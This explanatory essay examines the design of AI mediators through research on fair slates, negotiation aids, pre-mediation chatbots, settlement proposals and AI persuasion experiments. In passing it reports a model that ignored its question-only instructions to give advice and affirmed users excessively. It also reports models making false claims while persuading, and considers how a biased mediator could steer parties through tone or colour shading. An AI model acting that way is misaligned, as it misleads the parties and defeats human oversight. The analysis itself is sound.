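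The principle is that if 100 people get a slate of five statements, any 20 people who want the same thing have a claim to one of them. More exactly, let *n* be the number of people and *k* the number of statements, and let *u*ᵢ(*s*) be person *i*'s rating of statement *s*. The method assigns each person to one statement on the slate, *w*(*i*), and gives every statement the same number of people as nearly as possible. The slate fails if there is a group *S* of at least *n*/*k* people, a statement *s* and a rating *t* such that, for everyone in *S*,

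*u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *t* and *u*ᵢ(*w*(*i*)) < *t*.

No group large enough to deserve its own statement should be able to point to a missing statement that meets a standard all of the group's assigned statements fail to meet. Fish and colleagues call this balanced justified representation.

The language model has two tasks. It predicts how a given person would rate a given statement, and it writes the best statement for a given set of people. For 100 people and five statements, "best" means that the 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The procedure is simple:

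1. The model writes the best statement for everyone.
2. The procedure assigns the 20 people who like it most to that statement and sets them aside.
3. The model writes the best statement for the remaining 80 people, and so on until there are five.

To see why this works, suppose that 20 people all rate some missing statement at 4 or more, and all rate their assigned statements below 4. When the procedure assigned the first of them, all 20 were still available, so the model could have written the missing statement and got a 20th-highest rating of at least 4. Since the model writes the best statement it can, the statement it chose must also have had a 20th-highest rating of at least 4. Everyone assigned to that statement must therefore have rated it at 4 or more, including the first of the 20, which contradicts the assumption.

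In a pilot, Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 to represent people's opinions about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. They produced a slate of five statements, and 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by it. This shows that a short list can satisfy most people on a topic where they have little to lose, but the pilot did not test how people would rate a slate if one of its statements would decide something as important as their water supply.

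### When the model's answers are biased

The proof assumes that the model does both tasks perfectly, but small errors in the predicted ratings weaken the guarantee without eliminating it. If no prediction is wrong by more than half a point, the same argument shows that the members of a group cannot all rate a missing statement at 4 while rating their assigned statements below 3.

Systematic bias is more serious. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If a model wrongly predicts that 20 such people will like a statement, the procedure assigns them to it and continues with everyone else. The slate looks fair according to the predicted preferences, and nobody would discover the error without asking the 20 people.

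The model may also fail to write a statement that people want. Suppose 20 of 100 residents would rate "Build a new pipeline" at 4 and their assigned statements at 2. If the model never proposes pipelines, because of its training or because its owner sells water meters, these residents will go unrepresented. The proof fails at the step where the model "could have written the missing statement". Accurate predictions do not help, because the model makes predictions only about statements that have been written.

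People can expose this kind of failure without examining the model. The 20 residents only need to write down the missing statement and show that they all rate it above the statements they were assigned. A designer could make this a rule. If 20 people sign a statement that they prefer to their assigned ones, the mediator would have to add it to the list, or at least draw up a new list. The residents would first have to find one another, which a map of opinions could help them do.

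Fair representation is also different from finding a compromise. Suppose six residents need a slate of two statements, and rate three possible statements from 0 to 4:

| Statement | Residents 1 to 3 | Residents 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Orchards have priority | 4 | 0 |
| Households have priority | 0 | 4 |
| Both towns take equal cuts | 2 | 2 |

The procedure would choose the first two statements, so everyone would have one they rate at 4. This slate meets the guarantee but leaves out the only statement that nobody rejects. Such a slate is useful for showing a council what its residents think, but much less useful for settling a dispute. If the two mayors were the only participants and the slate had two statements, the mediator could meet the guarantee by listing each mayor's own demand.

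## Negotiation aids: showing the range of possible deals or proposing one

A short list can't cover every deal that two negotiators might sign. If Alder and Birch have seven issues to settle and seven options on each, there are 823,543 possible deals. An AI mediator can help them search without arguing for anything. It can show which deals look achievable and let the parties choose, or it can search privately and propose one deal.

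### A heat map of likely agreements

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, tested such a display with 32 people who negotiated a property rental as tenants, with GPT-4 as the landlord. They bargained over one, three, five or seven issues, such as the rent, the deposit and pets. Each side had a private table showing how many points every option was worth to it. GPT-4 was instructed to maximise its own points and not to compromise just for the sake of compromise. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $30.

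One issue was which utilities the rent would include:

| Included in the rent | Tenant's points | Landlord's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Internet | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Internet and water | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Everything except electricity | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| All utilities | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| All utilities and cleaning | 100 | 35 | 135 |
| All-inclusive | 110 | 20 | 130 |

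Negotiators who split the difference would choose the middle row, for a total of 120 points. Choosing all utilities and cleaning would raise the total to 135, but the landlord would lose 30 points and would want something in return, such as a higher rent. At $2,000, the middle option for rent, each side gets 55 points. At $2,200, the tenant gets 20 and the landlord 95. Over the two issues together, the middle options give the tenant 110 points and the landlord 120, while all utilities and cleaning at $2,200 gives them 120 and 130. Both sides do better with the second deal, but neither can discover this from their own table.

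The aid was a grid with a row for each issue and a column for each option. It shaded an option green if the option was worth enough to the tenant and the landlord seemed likely to accept it. A bar underneath narrowed as the range of likely deals shrank, and its colour ran from red when that range favoured the landlord to green when it favoured the tenant. The aid gave no advice about what to offer.

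To estimate what the landlord would accept, the software used Bayesian updating, which means starting with a guess and revising it according to how well each possibility fits the new evidence. For each issue:

1. All seven options start with the same probability.
2. When the landlord proposes an option, the software multiplies that option's probability by 0.8, its immediate neighbours' by 0.4 and all the others' by 0.1.
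3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose the landlord first offers internet and water. That option rises to 40 per cent, its two neighbours rise to 20 per cent each, and the other four fall to 5 per cent each. If the landlord then offers everything except electricity, the two proposed options reach about 43 per cent each, and no other option has more than about 5 per cent. The full version also lowers the percentages for options outside the range of the landlord's past offers, and gives an offer less weight when the landlord has been erratic. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai based the numbers on a pilot and rules of thumb, and do not claim they are the best ones.

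### Better deals, but for one side's negotiator

Without the aid, participants' payoffs stayed about the same with three issues but fell sharply with five and again with seven. With the aid, they did not fall significantly. Deals over seven issues were also 12.4 points closer to efficient ones, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. The improvement was 5.5 points with three issues and almost nothing with one. People with the aid needed fewer turns, made smaller concessions and reported less effort and frustration. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai contradict themselves on whether the conversations became shorter or longer.

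These effects are large, but everyone completed four negotiations without the aid before getting it. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement, and it would probably help most in the complicated negotiations, where the aid seemed to work best. The researchers chose this order because people who had seen the map could not go back to negotiating as if they hadn't. A second group that negotiated eight times without the aid would have shown how much people improve through practice alone.

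The researchers also conclude that the aid did not redistribute value between the two sides, though the evidence for this is weaker. Tenants' payoffs and the joint total both rose, but they report no test of the landlord's payoff. They point out that tenants' payoffs stayed stable as the number of issues grew, which doesn't show how the two sides divided each deal.

For a neutral mediator, the larger gap is that the aid worked for only one party, using the tenant's actual points and a guess at the landlord's. With Alder and Birch, a designer could give each council a private map, but then neither could check whether the other had a better one. A single map that combined both councils' private limits would reveal each council's limits to the other.

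The other party can also manipulate the map, because it treats offers as evidence of what that party would accept. If a landlord would agree to include all utilities but keeps offering everything except electricity, the map will turn the worse deal dark green and fade the better one. The AI landlord's instructions did not mention the map, but Birch's lawyers would soon work out how to exploit it.

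A mediator that favoured one option could do something similar through the colours. In a worked example from Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, the landlord has alternated between all utilities and all utilities with cleaning. Their formula gives both options the maximum shade, although the second is worth 20 points more to the tenant, so the map does not single out either one. A small change to the formula could make one option stand out, which would turn the display into a recommendation without any written argument.

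Finally, the grid treats each issue separately. It can suggest that the landlord would accept cleaning or a certain rent, but the user still has to think of trading one for the other.

### Preparing each side in private

The heat map relied on preferences inferred from the landlord's offers, whereas a mediator can ask about them. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI system for pre-mediation, the private conversation with each party before they all meet. They cite a survey in which 34 per cent of mediators held no substantive conversation of this kind in civil cases, and 61 per cent held none in family cases.

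The system is a pipeline of four modules, all running on GPT-4o. The first uses what the person writes to estimate their priorities, emotions and willingness to cooperate. The second uses those estimates to converse with the person. The third, the critic, reviews every message before the person sees it, and the fourth summarises the conversation for a human mediator.

The conversation module's instructions limited it strictly to asking questions and barred it from suggesting outcomes or offering solutions. It followed them loosely in the sample conversation that Bergen and Kraus publish. When a participant said they didn't want to dust or vacuum, the module replied that this was reasonable and that the key was to pair it with a chore they would do. When the participant worried about looking lazy, it suggested raising the concern openly with the others. Neither reply contained a question.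 The critic's criteria covered length, repetition, the number of questions and even dashes, but not advice, so it had no rule against such suggestions.

In the first study, 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to professional mediators, for eight to ten minutes. Both groups came to trust the mediator more and became more confident that the outcome would be good for everyone. The AI inferred participants' preferences more accurately than the professionals did. Its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.61, 36 per cent lower than the professionals' 0.95.

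If that result holds outside a student exercise, it matters for any restricted mediator, because finding trades starts with knowing what each side cares about. But the pipeline cannot find trades on its own, since each conversation involves only one party and uses no information about what the others want. Bergen and Kraus leave the task of combining the conversations to the human mediator who reads the summaries. They have not yet tested whether the preparation leads to better agreements.

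### Influence through tone

The AI's main fault was too much encouragement. It affirmed what the participant had said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators, and users often said it was "too positive". Participants rated the three issues as more important after talking to the AI than before, by an average of 0.20 points on a five-point scale, whereas those who talked to a human mediator rated them 0.36 points less important.

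This is a bad sign for a negotiation, because people who care more about every issue have less to trade. The AI did not argue for any position, but its encouragement may have made people more attached to their own. However, the groups were small and the AI differed from the professionals in other ways, so the encouragement may not have been the cause.

The critic had rejected only 2.6 per cent of messages. It judged them one at a time, and a single friendly remark is harmless. For a second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the conversation module to affirm people less, challenge vague answers, ask how a roommate might see things differently and test whether people's hopes were realistic. They also gave the critic stricter criteria, and it intervened in 22.2 per cent of messages. Affirmation fell to 16.8 per cent, slightly below the professionals' rate.

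Participants' confidence in their ability to negotiate still rose, but their trust rose less than in the first study, and the increase was no longer significant. Bergen and Kraus do not report whether participants became more flexible about the three issues, so it is unclear whether the new prompts solved the problem they were meant to address.

A biased mediator could talk to Alder in the encouraging style and to Birch in the challenging one. Alder's councillors would leave convinced that their demands were reasonable, while Birch's would have spent the conversation thinking about what could go wrong and would probably concede more. Each message could pass the filter, and neither town would see the other's conversation. As with uneven questioning, an auditor would catch this only by comparing the two conversations.

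The effect of a warm tone may also depend on whether people know they are talking to an AI. The pipeline's instructions were not to mention being an AI unless someone asked. McLaughlin, in *AI and Mediation*, a presentation for a 2026 panel at UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, cites research in which AI-written replies made people feel heard, but much less so once they knew a machine had written them. Disclosure might therefore reduce rapport, but mediation is supposed to let people make an informed choice about the process, and they can't do that without disclosure.

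### One proposal at the start

Adri, an AI mediator made by the company Dyspute.ai, proposes a deal before the bargaining starts. *Meet Adri*, an interview with the company's founder, Renee Jackson, in the American Arbitration Association's Mediation Magazine, explains that it handles disputes too small to justify a mediator's fee, such as a withheld deposit. Adri talks to each party in private, reads their documents and looks for common ground, then makes a non-binding settlement proposal. The parties vote on it, and can then vote on revised proposals, change the terms or make their own offers. A human mediator can see everything, including the private chats, and step in.

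Jackson has restricted Adri in other ways. It does no legal analysis, is told to work only from the case file, and doesn't estimate anyone's chance of winning, although mediation providers have asked for something similar. Jackson fears that people would rely too heavily on such an estimate, given that language models give upbeat assessments of anyone's case. Under these restrictions, Adri may tell a landlord and tenant that $600 would be a sensible settlement, but not that the law is on the landlord's side.

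An immediate proposal saves the parties the time they would spend deciding who makes the first offer and how extreme it should be. Adri also has agenda power, though less than the water board had, because the parties can make counteroffers. The pilot programmes had only just started when the interview appeared, so there was no evidence yet on how many disputes Adri settles or how satisfied people are with the results.

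The first number people see tends to pull their later judgements towards it, an effect called anchoring, and counteroffers do not remove it. Suppose a tenant wants a $1,000 deposit back, and each side would privately accept anything from $400 to $800. Adri could defend a proposal of $500 or $700 equally well, and the two sides would probably haggle around whichever figure they saw first. Something like this happened to Lina, the mediator whose parties kept comparing offers with a figure an AI system had suggested.

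McLaughlin cites a study of 24,000 negotiations between AI agents in which buyers had an 18.6 per cent advantage over suppliers, driven by differences in anchoring. That is only loosely relevant to people who receive a mediator's proposal. Dyspute.ai could measure directly how much its proposals anchor settlements by choosing at random between two defensible proposals. If tenants who saw $700 settled for an average of $100 more than those who saw $500, half of the $200 difference between the proposals would have carried over into the settlements.

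Some of that effect could be reasonable. Adri has heard both sides in confidence, so a proposal of $700 may be a clue that the landlord would pay that much. For the same reason, a proposal can leak private information.

Human mediators who make a proposal usually keep each side's answer secret unless both accept. Adri shows each party how the other voted, though it keeps their written feedback private. If the tenant accepts $600 and the landlord rejects it, the landlord learns that $600 would have been enough and can offer $500 instead. A tenant who expects this may reject a proposal they would have been happy with.

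### When preparation becomes intervention

McLaughlin asked, for the UNCITRAL panel, whether it is preparation or intervention when an AI generates a settlement structure and the human mediator presents it without material changes. The question applies to designs like these. The Singapore International Mediation Centre's system, MAIA, is supposed to do only preparation. It builds timelines, lists where the parties agree and differ, and drafts initial agreements for lawyers to revise. Professionals check its output, and it doesn't intervene in the mediation sessions.

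One of McLaughlin's options for regulation is to set different standards for case preparation and live sessions. Anchoring is a reason to base the standards instead on whether terms chosen by the AI reach the parties. A figure that an AI chose during preparation will influence them just as much when a human reads it out, and perhaps more, because they may trust the human's judgement. Human review is a safeguard only if the mediator might propose something else. Reading the AI's draft may anchor the mediator too, so it would help if they wrote down a range of fair outcomes first.

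People may also fail to notice that a friendly message contains a proposal. In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human writers on 50 invented disputes, and raters judged the AI's messages at least as good in 84 per cent of them. Raters marked the humans down for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault. In one dispute, about an embarrassing photo on social media, the human writer told the person who had posted it to delete it because keeping it up was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny, and the rater preferred this, although it was just as specific. Neither the writers nor the raters had mediation experience, and a professional might have judged the two messages differently.

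### The limit on what any mediator can achieve

Some good deals will fail whatever the mediator says. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a sale between two parties.

Suppose Birch wants to buy a season's water from Alder. The water could be worth anything from nothing to $1 million to each town, with every value equally likely, and each town knows only its own figure. They should trade whenever the water is worth more to Birch than to Alder. But Birch has a reason to understate its figure and Alder has a reason to overstate its own, so bluffing may prevent a deal that would have benefited both.

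A mediator could remove the motive to bluff by setting each town a price that doesn't depend on its own report. If the water is worth $600,000 to Birch and $400,000 to Alder, Birch would pay $400,000 and Alder would receive $600,000. Neither could get a better price by lying. But the mediator would have to contribute the $200,000 difference, which is equal to the whole gain from the trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens if both parties can walk away, nobody subsidises the deal and their possible values overlap as they do here. In this example, the best procedure completes a sale only if the water is worth at least $250,000 more to Birch than to Alder, and it captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

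The same limit applies to a mediator that is free to argue, so designers should not blame the restriction for these lost deals. The proof also assumes that both sides are purely self-interested and calculate perfectly. Two towns that must deal with each other again next year may be more honest than the proof assumes.

### Recommendations that nobody has to accept

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reached a more hopeful conclusion about disputes where the alternative to agreement is a costly fight. The paper is about wars, but the same reasoning works for a lawsuit. The numbers below match those in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), a laboratory test of the theory.

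Suppose the disputed water is worth 100 points and a lawsuit would use up 30 of them. Each town's lawyers know whether its own case is strong or weak, and strong and weak cases are equally likely. In court, a strong case beats a weak one and wins the remaining 70 points, while two equal cases get 35 each. A town with a strong case can expect 52.5 points from suing, so it will turn down an equal split of 50.

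The mediator asks each town in private how strong its case is, and then follows a rule that both towns know:

| What the towns report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 in five cases out of eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 in half of cases, otherwise quits, and they go to court |

A weak town that tells the truth expects 43.75 points. If it pretends to be strong, it gets more from a weak opponent but risks ending up in court against a strong one. Its expected score is still 43.75, so it gains nothing by lying.

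A strong town that receives a 50–50 recommendation doesn't know whether the other town is weak (a 3/7 chance) or strong (a 4/7 chance). Suing would bring an average of (3/7 × 70) + (4/7 × 35) = 50 points, no more than the 50 it gets by accepting, so it has no reason to refuse. If everyone behaves this way, the towns avoid court 87.5 per cent of the time.

An arbitrator with the same information could order a split of 62.5 to 37.5 whenever a strong town faced a weak one. A mediator can't, because the strong town would sue for 70. But the mediator can give the strong town the same 62.5 on average by sometimes recommending 70 and sometimes 50. Hörner and colleagues prove that, in their model, a mediator who can only make recommendations prevents as many fights as an arbitrator who can enforce them. This mediator offers no arguments or facts, so a ban on advocacy would not make it less effective.

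### What confidentiality is worth

Requiring the mediator to show everything to everyone would do far more damage here. If a strong town can see that the other has admitted to a weak case, it will refuse an equal split, so the mediator has to recommend 70–30 every time the two differ. This makes claiming to be strong more attractive. If the mediator still quit in half of the cases where both towns claim to be strong, a weak town would expect 47.5 points from lying and only 40 from telling the truth. To make lying unprofitable, the mediator has to quit in four-fifths of those cases, which raises the towns' chance of ending up in court from 12.5 to 20 per cent.

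The mediator can still be open about its procedure. The rule in the table is public, and only the towns' answers are secret. A designer could likewise publish an AI mediator's code and let an independent auditor inspect its records without showing Birch what Alder said.

Secrecy would not help if only a third of towns had strong cases, because the best rule would then reveal the opponent's strength anyway. Hörner and colleagues also note that in a similar model, private meetings have no advantage when each side hides its own cost of fighting rather than its chance of winning.

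The theory also works only if the mediator will really quit. Two strong towns would both prefer 50 points to the 35 they would get in court, so quitting looks perverse once both have reported that they are strong. But if the towns expect the mediator to keep trying, weak ones will claim to be strong, and Hörner and colleagues argue that mediation may then be no better than direct talks. Fixed software could make the promise to quit more believable than a person could, but a vendor who charges per agreement would have good reason to remove that feature.

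### A test in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues had 144 people, most of them students, play this game for money. In some rounds the players sent messages about their strength directly to each other, and in others to a computer that followed the mediator's rule. The rule stayed on a screen in the room throughout.

Confidentiality made people more honest. Players with a weak position admitted it 57 per cent of the time to the computer, compared with 31 per cent when they wrote to their opponent. But players reached agreement no more often with the computer (55 per cent) than without it (57 per cent), and both rates were far below the theoretical maximum of 87.5 per cent.

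Part of the trouble was that the computer often quit because many weak players still claimed to be strong. Strong players who had told the truth also rejected more than a third of the 50–50 recommendations. The rule makes accepting exactly as good as fighting for them. If even a few weak players pretend to be strong, a 50–50 recommendation is more likely to come with a weak opponent, and fighting becomes the better choice. A practical mediator would need to leave some margin, for example by offering strong parties a little more, and settle for a lower rate of agreement than the ideal.

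The computer also gave no explanation with its recommendations. A mediator might get more of them accepted by telling a strong town that suing would bring it no more than 50 points on average. If people were reporting honestly, that statement would be accurate and would give the town a reason to settle.

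## Facts without advocacy: what persuasion experiments found

Several large experiments on AI persuasion cast doubt on the assumption that an AI system has much less influence when it informs people than when it tries to persuade them. Many restricted designs for AI mediators rely on that assumption. They would let a mediator tell a town what it could expect to gain from a lawsuit, for example, because this supplies a fact and leaves the decision to the council. The participants in the experiments were individuals talking to a chatbot, with no dispute to settle, but the results give a good idea of which parts of a conversation change people's minds.

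### Taking a persuasive dialogue apart

In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand altered a persuasive AI one feature at a time. Their first experiment involved 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and an AI summarized this in one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4, and rated it again.

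In the full version, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to persuade people that the theory was false, and to respond to the reasons they had given. Five other versions each changed one thing:

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Full version | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
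| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 may not use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the full one. GPT-4 still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but it could not offer evidence, counterarguments or alternative explanations. It used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead, and 91 per cent of its opening messages asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. This advocacy without facts had about a third of the effect of the full version, which was matched by the version that gave facts without an instruction to persuade. Because the ban covered evidence, sources and logic together, the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

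An experiment on elections, where there is no correct answer, had a similar result. Before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 percentage points. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland when the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts.

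The evidence that the instruction to inform made no difference is less precise, because only 127 people talked to that version. In each comparison that found no difference, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the full effect, and a lower chance of detecting smaller gaps. The best estimate is that informing worked as well as persuading, but the data are also compatible with informing being about a third less effective.

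### What the instruction to inform changed

With the instruction, GPT-4 did much less to build rapport and find common ground. It still rebutted people's claims with evidence about as much as it did without the instruction, and a slightly larger share of its own claims were specific statements of fact.

The instructions did not name a side but told GPT-4 to describe the main evidence, explain why particular claims were true or false, and say what this meant for the theory as a whole. Since the evidence is heavily against most popular conspiracy theories, even-handed instructions could still produce a conversation that mostly supported one side and ended with a verdict.

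A mediator who did this would be evaluative, like the one who tells Birch what a judge would probably award. A stricter rule could let the mediator cite evidence but forbid it to say which side the evidence favors. *Just the Facts* did not test this. Such a rule would probably reduce the mediator's influence somewhat, but people can draw their own conclusions. If Birch's council learns that courts have sided with the older user in nine of the last ten cases, it can see that its own case looks weak without being told.

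A model told to give facts and not persuade kept most of its influence when the facts it gave still favoured one side. A ban on advocacy removes pleading, flattery and emotional appeals, which seem to have contributed little to the effect. When the researchers analysed GPT-4's messages, larger falls in belief were associated with more evidence and more use of sources, but not with more rapport, stories or empathy.

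A model may also shift opinions when nobody has asked for its own. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events influenced people's social and political opinions, although the summaries were not meant to persuade.

### Warnings, single messages and personal details

Other common safeguards also left most of the effect in place. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken the effect, which fits Coben's point that someone who recognises a technique may still respond to it. The effect also did not depend on people seeing the AI as an impartial machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that the AI was less persuasive when it was described as an expert, with the implication that the expert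 was human. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even people with fairly low trust moved by about 11 points. A label that made Birch's councillors a little more suspicious of their mediator would therefore probably leave it with considerable influence.

A designer might also remove the conversation. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, each of 903 people either had a full dialogue with GPT-5.2, read a single message from it that addressed their reasons, or chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. Compared with the unrelated chat, the single message had about 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58 to 100 per cent.

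*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models could change people's minds about political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message kept about two-thirds to 70 per cent of the effect. The messages did not respond to each reader's own reasons, which may explain part of the difference. A mediator that could only send each council one written briefing might still have well over half the influence of one that could talk to them.

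Giving the models personal information increased their persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average, and by no more than one point with any method. In some versions they were given the person's initial view and reasons, and in others also their age, gender and politics. The small increase is mildly reassuring about tailoring based on personal data. But the models could still respond to what people wrote during the conversation, so the result does not show that sending everyone the same text would be about as persuasive.

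### More claims, more influence

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested which persuasive strategies worked best. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible, while others were to use stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or provide plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average, 27 per cent more than the simple instruction. Appealing to moral values worked worse than the simple instruction.

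The researchers then counted the statements that a fact-checker could verify, a measure they call information density. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models with their developers' full training.

The number of claims also helps explain why AI now out-persuades human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy questions. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more.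 Professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of such conversations, did slightly worse than the debaters.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI and humans did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. This strong pattern does not prove that the claims changed people's opinions, since persuaders who make more claims may also write better or know more.

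Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the number of claims might matter. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one point a particular listener cares about. Or people may take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong. If the third explanation is right, a mediator's briefing with nine facts in favour of Alder's plan and three in favour of Birch's could influence a councillor who barely read it.

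Asking for more information does not make every model more persuasive, however. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people on the minimum wage and on university fees for illegal immigrants. In the first, the information instruction from the 2025 study made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, cutting the share of people it won over from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The estimates for the other three models were slightly higher with the instruction. A developer therefore can't predict a mediator's influence from the wording of its instructions, and would have to measure it for each model.

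### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims, using an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81 per cent were accurate. But the instruction to provide information made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

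The errors do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that models make more mistakes when they try to produce a lot of facts.

Inaccurate claims are still a serious problem for a mediator, because listeners were bad at spotting them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked just as closely as accurate ones to listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Birch's councillors could find a session informative and still leave with a mistaken view of the law.

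Errors may also favour one side without anyone intending it. Science in Poland reports that in the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made inaccurate claims more often than those supporting centrists. A mediator that was less accurate about farming than about household supply could be similarly biased between Alder and Birch. Auditors would need to check accuracy separately for the claims that helped each side.

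One remedy is to tell the model to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o argued either for the theory or against it. The table shows how far it moved people toward its assigned side, with and without an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

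| | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy rule | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Accuracy rule | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

The rule made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but not significantly less effective at arguing against them. When it argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were explicitly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. Part of the improvement came about because GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than without the rule.

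These figures allow a rough version of the test that compares two mediators with opposite goals under the same restriction. The two versions of GPT-4o moved people about 25 points apart without an instruction to be accurate and about 16 points apart with it. The instruction removed over a third of the difference made by the model's goal, which is a useful result for such a simple safeguard. The rest remained partly because a model can mislead people with carefully selected true statements.

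Corrections can also help. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims that GPT-4o had made without the accuracy rule, people believed the theory less than they had before the first conversation. In a mediation, the correction would have to come before anyone signed an agreement.

### The case for influence by evidence

One can accept all these findings and still see nothing wrong with a mediator that influences people through facts. If Birch's council thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning in court and past judgments suggest 20 per cent, it should change its mind. A mediator whose evidence never affected anyone's position would be of little use. Human mediators also correct such expectations, and doing so is persuasion rather than manipulation as long as the parties can examine the evidence.

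Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes a democratic ideal in which people consider the evidence for a range of viewpoints and change their opinions in response to the "unforced force of the better argument", a phrase associated with Habermas. The conspiracy experiments come fairly close to this ideal. A model showed people relevant evidence about beliefs that were mostly false, and they became less confident in them. Under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o also had much more influence when the position it argued for was true. Designing a mediator without this kind of influence would be a mistake.

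Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that because AI persuades largely by supplying information, it could leave citizens better informed about politics, provided that the information is accurate and people can take it in. They add that AI should be compared with what people would otherwise have heard, much of which is already selective or misleading. Birch's councillors, for example, may currently get most of their legal information from a lawyer paid to represent them.

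This is a good reply to anyone who wants to eliminate a mediator's influence. It doesn't show that all influence through factual claims is acceptable, because it relies on people being able to examine the evidence. In the 2026 study, the AI sent messages of nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted about 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to think of objections. The reply therefore holds only if somebody with more time, such as an independent expert or each side's own adviser, checks the claims.

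Argyle adds the condition that people can consider reliable information about many positions. In most of the experiments, participants heard one persuader argue for one position.

### Evidence for both sides

People would normally expect a mediator to give evidence that helps each party. None of the experiments described here tested this, so they cannot show how much influence such evidence would have. If persuasion grows with the number of claims, a mediator might stay roughly neutral by presenting the same number for each side. But equal numbers can also mislead. If courts have sided with the older user in nine cases out of ten, a briefing that describes one judgment for Alder and one for Birch makes the law look evenly balanced.

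Evidence in a dispute also reaches two parties. Suppose the mediator sends the town councils of Alder and Birch the same ten facts, most of which favour Alder. Birch may lower its demands, as people in the experiments lowered their confidence, but Alder may raise its own. They could end up as far apart as before, or reach a deal much closer to Alder's original plan. Persuasion experiments measure how one person's views change, so they don't capture this effect.

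A useful trial would randomly assign pairs of negotiators to receive facts that favour one side, facts that favour the other, or a balanced set. Half of each group would also receive a verdict. Comparing their agreements would show whether balance removes the mediator's influence and how much of any remaining influence comes from the verdict.

### Interests and values

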